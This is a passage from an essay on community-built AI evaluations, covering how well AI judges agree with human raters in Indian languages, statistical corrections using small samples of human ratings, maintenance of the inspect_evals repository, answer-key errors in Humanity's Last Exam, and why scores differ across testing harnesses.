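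Some judgments already look suitable for automation. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health in each of 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of them.

The usual measure for such labels is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

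κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators (kappa 0.64) was almost as high as agreement between annotators (0.67). GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and lowest for prompts the team had deliberately made tricky (0.56). In Samiksha, by comparison, kappa was 0.13 when AI judges and people chose between pairs of health answers.

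An AI judge can have a good kappa and still make errors that matter. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 labelled replies and found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had marked safe and 15 safe ones that it had marked unsafe. Errors in that proportion would make models look safer than they are.

Recognising a refusal is easier still. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma 4 to decide whether models had refused a request. A native speaker of each of five Indian languages reviewed 320 of Gemma's labels. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada. These figures may somewhat overstate agreement, because each language had one reviewer, who could see Gemma's label before deciding.

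Telugu was the exception, with a kappa of only 0.56. The reviewer agreed with 79% of Gemma 4's labels, but chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. In every disagreement, Gemma 4 found a refusal where the reviewer saw compliance, and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 cases. Comparing Gemma 4 only with a second AI judge, GPT-6 Luna, would have missed the problem, because the two agreed about as well in Telugu as in the other languages, at 0.88.

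A refusal is easy to judge because the judge needs only the reply and doesn't have to know who asked or where they live. But a rater deciding whether health advice is helpful may draw on what the nearest clinic charges or what a mother-in-law will say, and neither is in the prompt. Harmful requests also tend to produce obvious contrasts, with one model refusing and another complying. Samiksha's answers came from three capable models given the same instructions and word limit, so many probably differed only slightly, and small differences are hard for anyone to rank consistently.

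This suggests a different division of work, in which communities write down what they know as criteria and AI judges apply them. It took the health experts in Samiksha's workshops to notice the danger of home remedies beside urgent medical advice, but once that is written down as a criterion, a judge can check the text for it. The idea is plausible, though its best support in the Indian data is a single verifiable criterion, and nobody has rewritten Samiksha's vague criteria to see whether agreement improves.

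How well a judge agrees with people in one language is a poor guide to how well it will in another. In *IndicSafe*, kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Telugu was the problem language in Garg and colleagues' study, yet in *Pariksha* it was the language in which judges agreed with people almost as well as with each other. Researchers often don't check their judge in every language they use it for. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that 23 of 33 papers on multilingual judging compared their judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Some of these checked only where it was convenient, including one team that built a judge for five languages but tested it against people only in English. Of the eight papers with no check, three used judges in languages with little training data, where errors are most likely.

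### How much agreement is possible?

A more pessimistic explanation for the low correlations is that raters within a community disagree with each other. If two people from the same community give the same answer different scores, no judge can match both of them, so the AI judges may have done about as well as anyone could.

Researchers can test whether AI judges can stand in for community raters. Suppose each rating is the community's average opinion plus the rater's own deviation, and different raters' deviations are unrelated. If the correlation between two raters is h, the correlation between one rater and the average opinion of a very large group is √h. A perfect judge, one that always gave this average opinion, would therefore correlate with a single rater at only √h.

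The ceiling on a judge's correlation with human ratings is the square root of the correlation between two raters, so it is higher than the raters' correlation with each other. In *Pariksha*, two raters correlated at 0.36 on language quality, so a perfect judge would have reached 0.60, but the actual judges reached 0.21. The ceiling was also 0.60 for invented facts, where the judges reached 0.24, and 0.69 for the verifiable criterion, where they reached 0.42. Disagreement among people explains only some of the shortfall, since the judges were well below the ceiling on all three criteria.

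Dividing a judge's correlation with a single rater by √h gives an estimate of its correlation with the community's average opinion, which is 0.35 for language quality, 0.40 for invented facts and 0.61 for the verifiable criterion. The data fit this model well. Under the model, a judge with a correlation of 0.418 with one rater should reach 0.519 with the average of three, which is what Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Comparing that 0.519 with the 0.474 correlation between two people makes the judge look better than a person, but only because the judge was compared with an average and the people with individuals.

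Samiksha gives no figure for agreement between its human raters, but for the judges' correlation of 0.13 to be the highest possible, two raters would have to correlate at only 0.13², or about 0.017. They would be scoring almost at random. This is unlikely but possible, since a strict rater and a lenient one who each read different questions would add a lot of noise. If Samiksha's raters agreed about as well as *Pariksha*'s, the highest possible correlation was near 0.60, and the judges reached less than a quarter of it.

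The model treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion, but disagreement in a community may reflect a real division, for example between young mothers and their in-laws. A judge that perfectly reproduced the average would then suit neither group. Researchers can detect such a division only if they record who gave each rating.

### Correcting the judge with a few human ratings

A community need not choose between people and judges. It can let a judge score everything, ask people to rate a random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) worked out the statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let N be the number of answers that only the judge scores and n the number that both the judge and people score. The estimate of the average human score is

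estimate = J_N − (J_n − H_n)

where J_N is the judge's average on the large set, and J_n and H_n are the judge's and the people's averages on the small one. Suppose a judge passes 92% of 5,000 answers. On another 200, chosen at random, it passes 93% and people pass 70%. The judge is 23 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 92 − 23 = 69%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the small set is a random sample of the same kind of answers. If volunteers rate only the answers that catch their eye, the guarantee is lost. The 95% margin of error is

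1.96 × √(V_d / n + V_J / N)

where V_d is the variance of the difference between judge and human scores, and V_J is the variance of the judge's scores.

A poor judge makes V_d large. If judge and human scores have the same spread and correlate at r, V_d is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the human scores. At r = 0.13, V_d is 1.74 times that variance, so the community would need 74% more human ratings than if it ignored the judge. Under these conditions, the method helps only when r is above 0.5.

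*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, w, on the judge's contribution:

estimate = H_n + w(J_N − J_n)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With unlimited judge scores, the best weight is r × (standard deviation of the human scores) / (standard deviation of the judge's scores), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The variance of the estimate then falls from V/n to (1 − r²)V/n, where V is the variance of the human scores and n is the number of human ratings, because the judge's scores can account for only a share r² of V. A community therefore needs (1 − r²)n human ratings to match the precision of n human ratings without the judge.

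| Correlation with people | Example | Saving | Human ratings needed instead of 810 | Money saved per model at Rs. 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Samiksha pilot | 1.7% | 797 | Rs. 260 |
| 0.184 | Best tuned judge on Samiksha | 3.4% | 783 | Rs. 540 |
| 0.24 | Invented facts in *Pariksha* | 5.7% | 764 | Rs. 920 |
| 0.42 | Verifiable criterion in *Pariksha* | 17% | 669 | Rs. 2,820 |
| 0.70 | Hypothetical | 49% | 414 | Rs. 7,920 |

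At the pilot's correlation, the judge would save about $3 per model. Even a correlation of 0.7, which most researchers would call strong, only halves the number of human ratings needed. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) derives the same rule for comparisons between two chatbots and tests it. Ready-made judges reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.2%, and judges trained on human preferences reduced it by up to 24.8%. These reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50.

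These savings require far more judge scores than human ratings. If the judge scores only as many extra answers as people rate, the saving is halved. Each extra answer needs a new question, and in Samiksha a new question cost half as much as a rating, so a small test can't get the full saving cheaply.

The method is also least useful where ratings are scarcest, because the community has to estimate the best weight from the same few ratings. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu et al., 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the judge improves the estimate only if its correlation with people exceeds 1/√(n − 2). At a correlation of 0.13, the community needs at least 62 human ratings, and with fewer it does better without the judge. Samiksha's expanded round had about 23 ratings per language and domain for many models, so a judge would need a correlation of about 0.22 to help.

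Researchers are looking for ways to learn more from the same number of ratings. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of people's choices between chatbot answers, and a second program learned to predict from the text when GPT-5.2 would agree. That could let evaluators use the AI judge only where it is likely to match people's choices. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next, so raters can concentrate on close contests.

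All of these methods correct averages, so a community can use them to learn that 69% of a model's answers are acceptable, but not which of the others might hurt someone. A correction based on ratings pooled from several languages can also be accurate overall but wrong for each language. Measuring how well a model does in Telugu therefore still requires Telugu speakers to rate some Telugu answers.

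### When could a community safely delegate?

A health organisation can't tell from a correlation how often it would choose the wrong chatbot by trusting an AI judge. Researchers could find out by comparing the decisions a community would make with and without its raters.

Organisations working in five Indian languages would each supply 300 health questions. Six models would answer them, three already available and three released after the researchers had fixed the judge and its instructions. Three local people would independently rate each of the 9,000 answers, and each rating would carry a code identifying the rater. At Samiksha's rate, the 27,000 ratings would cost Rs. 540,000, or about $6,300.

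Raters and the AI judge would assess whether each answer refuses the request, whether it says when to see a doctor, and whether it is helpful. A fourth criterion would replace "helpful" with specific statements written by the local organisation, such as "does not suggest a home remedy for an emergency". Comparing the results for "helpful" with those for the specific statements would show whether a community can make its knowledge easier for a machine to apply by spelling it out.

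Before seeing any results, each organisation would set a pass mark, such as 80% acceptable answers. The full set of human ratings would then determine whether each model passes in each language on each criterion, giving 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 decisions. With 300 answers the margin of error is about five points, so the researchers would exclude models that score within that margin of the pass mark.

The researchers would then make the same decisions with fewer human ratings, using the judge alone, 50 randomly chosen human ratings alone, or those 50 ratings combined with the judge's scores by the weighted formula. Fifty ratings alone have a margin of error of about 11 points, which a judge would have to improve on. The researchers would count wrong passes separately from wrong failures, because passing a bad chatbot does more harm than failing a good one. They would also repeat the count for older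 and younger raters, in case the judge reflects only one group's opinion.

A community could reasonably delegate a criterion to an AI judge if the judge alone produced no more wrong passes than 50 human ratings did, including on the three models released later. It should still be cautious, because each criterion would have at most 30 decisions, and a judge that made no mistakes in 30 could still be wrong up to one time in ten. The community would also need to repeat a smaller version of the check whenever it changed the judge or added a language.

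## Do community-made tests stay correct and usable as their number grows?

Human ratings can correct a biased judge, but not faulty questions or code. Tests can have three kinds of problems. An item can be wrong because its author made a mistake or because the facts have since changed, as when a state replaces a health scheme. The code can stop running or give different scores when someone updates software it depends on. Models can also improve until nearly all of them pass and the test no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation.

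Correcting a faulty question takes someone who knows the subject, fixing code takes a programmer, and updating a saturated test takes harder questions. It isn't always obvious which repair a test needs. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and an observer could easily conclude that models still have something to learn.

Saturation probably matters least to a community. A clinic can't use a test that every chatbot passes to choose between them, but it can rerun the test after an update to check whether a chatbot has got worse.

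### How inspect_evals checks a contribution

Much of what has been published about keeping test code working comes from inspect_evals, an open repository of evaluations that run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The institute set it up with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Volunteers write much of the code, but they usually port benchmarks that somebody else has published, so the repository is community-maintained more than community-led. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests from major laboratories and credible academic groups, and generally rules out tests by individuals that nobody else has published or adopted. The collection includes questions about Ugandan culture and Thai school exams, but most of it is well-known benchmarks in fields such as coding, science and security.

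*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a repository that grew to more than 70 evaluations in its first eight months. Volunteers work in five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers under one technical project manager. After a week of induction, each volunteer writes a plan that covers what the evaluation measures, how it scores answers and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer review the plan before coding starts and the draft code later. Volunteers also pair up to try each other's evaluations on part of the data.

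Automated tests then check that the code works, and people read the logs to make sure that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks. This catches broken tools, which make a model look worse than it is, and tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Finally, the volunteer runs a leading model and compares its score with the published one. A gap of more than 5% requires an investigation.

Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so volunteers often run a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the items. This weakens the 5% rule. With 100 items and a model that gets about half of them right, a faithful port will miss the published score by more than five points about one time in three. The check will catch a badly wrong scoring rule, but it can't distinguish a small mistake from chance variation.

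Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To decide how often to repeat a test, the maintainers ask a model 100 questions ten times each. They work out the average variance among answers to the same question (W) and the variance between the questions' average scores (B). With N questions and K repeats, the variance of the final score is

(B + W/K) / N.

Repeated runs reduce only the W part, so the maintainers stop once W/K is much smaller than B. For a test with 105 questions, as in AI4Math, a single run has a 95% margin of error of 9.6 percentage points if B is 0.15 and W is 0.10. Five runs reduce the margin to 7.9 points, and no number of runs can reduce it below 7.4. Adding questions therefore helps a small community test more than adding runs.

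Abbas and colleagues concluded that cohorts let them accept more contributions without lowering quality, but they don't report how many ports later turned out to be faulty. Gaps between reproduced and published scores were fairly common because researchers often don't publish the exact model version or settings they used, and some of the original code had bugs.

Several problems remain open. Someone has to repeat the manual checks whenever an evaluation changes. Researchers have no standard, trusted way to run models on held-out items without leaking them. Organisations waste money rerunning the same tests because they have no shared database of results they trust. The maintainers would also like to choose subsets for checking by difficulty or task type, since a random sample can miss rare but important cases. Mistakes in a shared repository also spread, because everyone who installs a faulty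 evaluation gets the same wrong score.

### From 70 evaluations to a register

By September 2025 the repository held more than 90 evaluations. According to Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a funding appeal from that autumn, the team had asked the UK institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, but its capacity instead fell from 1.5 posts to 1.2, or about one post for every 75 evaluations. Users at the British and American government institutes complained that they had to recheck implementations themselves. One Hugging Face software update had stopped some evaluations from working. Updates can also change how a test behaves without causing a crash, which is more dangerous because users may not notice the problem.

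On 8 May 2026, with more than 120 evaluations in the collection, the Inspect Evals maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. *About the Register* gives two reasons. Evaluations need fixed versions of other software to stay reproducible, but those versions conflict when 120 evaluations share one package. Thorough checks also discourage contributors, while users want evaluations they can rely on. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one exact version of it.

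An update to one test can no longer break another, but each author has to keep their own code working. A charity that paid someone to build its test would need to find a programmer again whenever something broke.

The entry checks are also much lighter. According to the user guide for the Inspect Evals register, a program confirms that the code is public, that the exact version exists and that the test isn't a duplicate. Anthropic's Claude then checks that the code looks runnable and safe and matches its description. No compulsory check covers whether the answer key is right. The old standards for validity and scoring are now optional, though the maintainers plan to show users which ones each test meets.

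The maintainers still update the existing collection regularly. They published version 0.22.0 on 25 September (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, 2026) and had reached version 0.30.0 by 23 November. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now runs the project. But UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) also announces that only pre-approved contributors may change the code. Others can report faults and upload logs. The repository can therefore keep listing more tests, but the maintainers found that they couldn't keep adding tests that they check and repair themselves.

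### Humanity's Last Exam

A test can run without errors and still have wrong answers in its answer key. The best-known attempt to collect test questions through an open call is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers collected 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

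People reviewed a question only if the leading models of the time had failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and the organisers and trained experts made the final selection. But reviewers didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

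This screening probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Such a question nearly always passes the screen, because a model that answers it correctly gets marked wrong. If each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 3% had wrong keys, about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to review (16%) would have been bad. The students who built AI4Math took a similar risk when they used GPT-4 to remove easy problems, though they also checked one another's solutions.

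Phan and colleagues looked for errors before and after the release. Experts audited 300 questions, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, and experts audited another 300. In the second round, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, even after the question writers had a chance to defend them. After the release, the organisers paid the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions from scratch.

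FutureHouse, an outside research laboratory, found more errors when it used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

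In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They work at Alibaba, some on the team that trains the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models tried each question eight times, and internal experts then made the decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the faulty questions, and another expert chose between the proposals or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. In one medical question, for example, the answer key placed the damage that had paralysed an eye muscle in the wrong part of the brainstem.

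The remaining 689 questions are unresolved. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. In the humanities and social sciences, which are closer to what community evaluations usually test, they could confirm only about a quarter of the problem statements that had failed the first check, and left most of the others undecided.

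It would be wrong to conclude that almost three-quarters of the exam was faulty, because many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points on the whole exam, so the changed questions must make up about 9.95 / 38.0 = 26% of it. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. (These scores cover only the questions without images.)

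| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 |

The errors had lowered every model's score, but correcting them left the ranking unchanged except for a tie for fourth place. A community may therefore still be able to identify the best of several chatbots when a fair number of its answer keys are wrong. But if it has set a pass mark, say 80% acceptable answers, those errors could lead it to reject a good chatbot.

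The gains may also be slightly overstated. Models helped find the errors and suggested corrections, so the new answer keys could be biased towards answers that models tend to give. However, experts made the final decisions, and Qwen gained no more than competing models.

The exam is also getting easier for new models. The best score in the original paper was 13.4%. About a year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the uncorrected questions, and stronger models have come out since. The organisers and outside groups were still correcting the exam as scores rose.

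### Auditing benchmarks with AI

Checking 2,500 questions took two teams of outside experts as well as Alibaba's own, which few communities could afford. AI offers cheaper methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians let all the contributors to a workshop see one another's questions, then had a language model review each one for mistakes. They returned the questions that no model had solved to the people who wrote them to recheck.

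In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, which covered 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks. They chose benchmarks that developers had used to present five recent models, and added others from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Every task needed an answer or a test that could show whether a solution was correct. They left out benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, a rule that would exclude most of what Samiksha's raters did.

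One AI agent downloads a benchmark's files and puts them in a standard format. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then checks each task for faults in the instructions, the computing environment and the grading. A task might require a program that isn't installed, or its grading might accept only one of several correct ways to sort a list. The agent has to point to the file that shows the fault and suggest a repair. The agent rates a fault as major if it makes the task unsolvable, and minor if an expert could work around it.

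The agent found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but about 42% in both medicine and safety. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the safety faults to unreliable LLM judges and tests that cover too little. Community tests of medical or legal advice often depend on rubrics and LLM judges too, so their rate of major faults is probably higher than the rate in mathematics.

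Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If those rates held for all the major findings, the share of tasks with major faults would be between 19% and 23% rather than 25.7%. This estimate is rough because one task can have several findings. The agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, had fixed 21 faults on their own. An earlier Claude model, which could also read records of AI agents attempting the tasks, found 14 of them in an audit, or 17 counting partial matches.

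Removing faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also changed some rankings. Part of the increase could come from removing hard tasks, whether or not they were faulty, because an auditor that sees models fail at a task may be quicker to find fault with it. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test against this explanation. Another useful check would be to remove equally hard tasks that the auditor had passed and compare the increase in scores.

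### Where the checker shares the mistake

AI maintenance looks most promising for code, because people can check the result. A community could run the same unchanged open model on the test after every software update. If the score moves by more than the usual variation between runs, a software change is probably the cause, and a coding agent can look for it. The inspect_evals maintainers encourage contributors to use coding agents, but a person must review and test the code.

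Tests of local knowledge are much harder to check. Wang's auditor can find a contradiction between two files, but the files may not include how people in Kolkata pay their electricity bills. A checker that assumed Bengali speakers were in Bangladesh, as some models in Samiksha did, would report a correct answer key as an error and approve a wrong one that named a Bangladeshi payment service.

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, as the two AI judges did on refusals in Telugu. But neither Zhai's team nor Wang's measured how often an AI checker is wrong on local questions.

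The difficulty is worse for community tests because models fail their best questions just as they fail questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose a community writes 1,000 questions. Fifty have wrong keys, and another 150 have correct keys but every model answers them incorrectly because none has learned the local facts. A program that flags every question all models fail would flag those 150 and up to 50 with wrong keys, so at least three-quarters of the flagged questions would be correct. Those correct questions are also the ones that make the test worth having. If a maintainer let AI change their keys to match the models' answers, the test would become easier and lose its main findings.

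Flagging can still save work if people make the decisions, as in Leipzig. Local reviewers would check 200 questions instead of 1,000. They would miss any wrong answer key that matched the models' answers, though, so they should also check a random sample of the unflagged questions.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

Researchers could measure this by putting known errors into tests and seeing who finds them. Six local organisations would each supply 200 questions, half about general medicine and half about matters such as local clinics, customs and prices. Local experts would first verify all 1,200 answers. The researchers would then replace 240 of them with wrong ones, 120 in each half. In 60 of each 120, the wrong answer would be the one that most models give. In the other 60, it would be one that models rarely give. (For general medicine, they might have to search hard for mistakes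 that most models still make.)

Four sets of checkers would go through the same questions without knowing which answers had changed:

- local reviewers who had not written any of the questions
- a single AI auditor
- three AI auditors from different developers, voting
- local reviewers who see only the questions an AI auditor has flagged, plus a random sample of the rest

Both groups of local reviewers would be paid for the same number of hours. The researchers would count how many planted errors each set of checkers found and how many correct questions it proposed to remove or change. They would also score several new models with each repaired test and compare those scores with the ones the verified answers give. With 60 errors of each kind, the margin of error on the share of each kind found would be at most about 13 percentage points.

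If AI checkers share the blind spots of the models under test, they should find a much smaller share of the errors that match the models' own answers than of other errors, and the gap should be widest on local questions. If using models from three developers works no better than using one, adding more AI checkers won't help. The researchers should report separately how often checkers remove correct local questions, because a checker could have excellent overall accuracy while removing most of the questions that the community can answer and the models can't.

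## Can the results of many small tests be compared and combined?

A test with a perfect answer key still gives an imprecise score, because its items are only a few of the many that the community could have written. If a model answers a share p of N items correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

AI4Math has 105 items. If a model gets 70% of them right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 105) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points, or a range of about 61% to 79%. If another group wrote 105 equally suitable items, the same model could easily score 65% or 75%.

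The formula makes small tests look slightly more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula is least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 84% to 100% for that model. For a score of 70% on 105 items, the Wilson interval is 61% to 78%, close to what the simple formula gives.

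Similar items are a bigger problem. Several questions may come from one writer or concern one clinic, and a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. Suppose 105 items form 15 groups of seven, and a model's results on two items from the same group correlate at 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2 times as large, and the margin of error grows from 8.8 points to 13.

### Ranking two models

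Suppose model A gets 74 of the 105 items right and model B gets 82, a lead of 7.6 points. If they had answered different sets of items, the margin on the difference would be about 12 points, and B's lead could be luck. But they answered the same items, so researchers can set aside those that both got right or both got wrong. Let a be the share of items that only A gets right and b the share that only B gets right. The standard error of the difference is

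√((a + b − (a − b)²) / N).

Two models' total scores aren't enough to tell which is better, so a community also has to publish the result for each item. Suppose model A's total is 74 and model B's is 82. If A alone is right on 2 items and B alone on 10, the margin of error is 6.3 points and B's lead is probably real. If A alone is right on 16 and B alone on 24, the margin of error is 11.7 points, which is larger than B's lead.

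*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way. On most benchmarks, when each model answers each item once, the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is about as wide as the margin on one model's score. By that rule, a 105-item test can distinguish models that are about nine points apart.

Asking each question several times can greatly reduce the difference in scores needed to tell two models apart. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points if researchers compare only their totals, by 8 if they compare question by question, and by 2 to 4 if they also average repeated answers. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so comparing question by question removes much of the variation between questions, and most of what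 remains is random variation in individual answers. In the inspect_evals calculation, extra runs made a single model's score only slightly more precise, but they can be the most efficient way to find out which of two models is better.

Leaderboards with far more questions have the same trouble when models have close scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of models that scored within two points of each other on *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of open models. For four of the pairs, telling the models apart would have required more questions than the benchmark had, and the other three pairs were too uncertain to call.

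### The same test in different hands

In 2023, people could find a score of either 63.7 or 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with roughly 16,000 questions. Sampling error on that many questions is less than one point, too small to explain the gap. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) reports that the scores came from two different harnesses, the software that runs and scores a test. One harness might accept the letter that a model writes, for instance, while another compares how probable the model finds the full text of each option. Anyone who runs a test today still has to choose the prompt wording, the number of worked examples, the maximum answer length and the scoring rule.

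The way testers reach a model also matters. Most harnesses use the developer interface (API), through which software sends questions directly to a model. Most people in a community use a chat product, where the company adds its own instructions, moderation and often web search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two. The researchers put 401 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question three times in each of four setups (API or chat product, with or without web search), which produced 4,812 responses.

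| Route to the model | Correct on BBQ | Correct on SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface, no search | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| Chat product, no search | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| Developer interface, search | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| Chat product, search | 75.9% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case, by up to eight points. On SafetyBench, it also reversed which of the two routes scored higher. The gaps between routes on BBQ are small enough to be due to chance. Individual answers varied more than the averages did. In the least stable condition, 21% of questions got different answers across three identical runs. The two routes also disagreed more often than repeated runs of the same route did.

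These were multiple-choice questions, and the choice between the developer interface and the chat product may matter more for tests scored with rubrics. On SafetyBench without search, 39.1% of replies from the developer interface contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% from the chat product. A rubric that rewards clear explanations would therefore score the two very differently, although their accuracy was nearly the same. With search on, the two had only about 4% of their cited web pages in common.

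Encarnación and colleagues studied one company's model for one week, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in other models. To test the chat product automatically, the team had to build browser automation and pace its requests, which would be difficult for a health charity. A charity could instead run its whole test through the developer interface, type 50 randomly chosen items into the chat product by hand, and publish both results.

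### What Every Eval Ever keeps

When two groups report different scores, a reader can work out why only if both recorded what they did. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, started Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to collect evaluation results in one format. A record gives:

- who ran the evaluation, and whether that was the model's developer
- the model, and the service or software that ran it
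- the settings, such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are)
- the score, how it was calculated and whether higher is better
- optionally, a separate file with every prompt, answer and item score

Comparing results item by item requires that optional file. For tests with an LLM judge, a record can also hold the judge's name and instructions.

Converters turn the logs of three common harnesses, including Inspect, into records, so contributors don't have to retype their results. Volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards. Before a maintainer accepts a submission, a program checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, and warns about likely duplicates. None of these steps establishes that a score is right. The project also accepts incomplete records, because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results.

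Maintainers never change a score once they have accepted it. To correct one, they add a new record and link the old one to it. They keep withdrawn records in place, labelled with the reason for withdrawal. If a developer contests an outsider's result, the maintainers can mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developer to submit another run. They don't decide which valid run is correct, so both LLaMA scores can remain, each with its harness named. This dispute procedure was still a proposal when Batzner and colleagues described it, because nobody had yet disputed a record.

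The paper counts 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. The number of distinct models is lower because some are counted under more than one spelling. For example, the list of the 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and around 99% don't include the name of the service that ran the model. The collection welcomes small local tests but has few of them. La Leaderboard, which covers languages of Spain and Latin America, accounts for five of the roughly 229,000 results.

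The most useful analyses draw on item-level records. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 benchmarks and compared each item's score with the published one. This revealed causes of disagreement that a comparison of averages would have missed. In one benchmark, the same instructions and random seed had picked an entirely different set of 1,000 examples because a software update had changed the order of the rows. In another, a model had scored zero on every item because its answers began with a new line, which the testing software treated as the end of the answer.

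When models work as agents, using tools over many steps, the program they run in can also change which model scores higher. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in a program called Claude Code, and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. In another program, CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%.

Results from different parties can be compared only where at least two of them have tested the same model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used data from Every Eval Ever and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in the collection had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. In 96.5% of all cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was missing.

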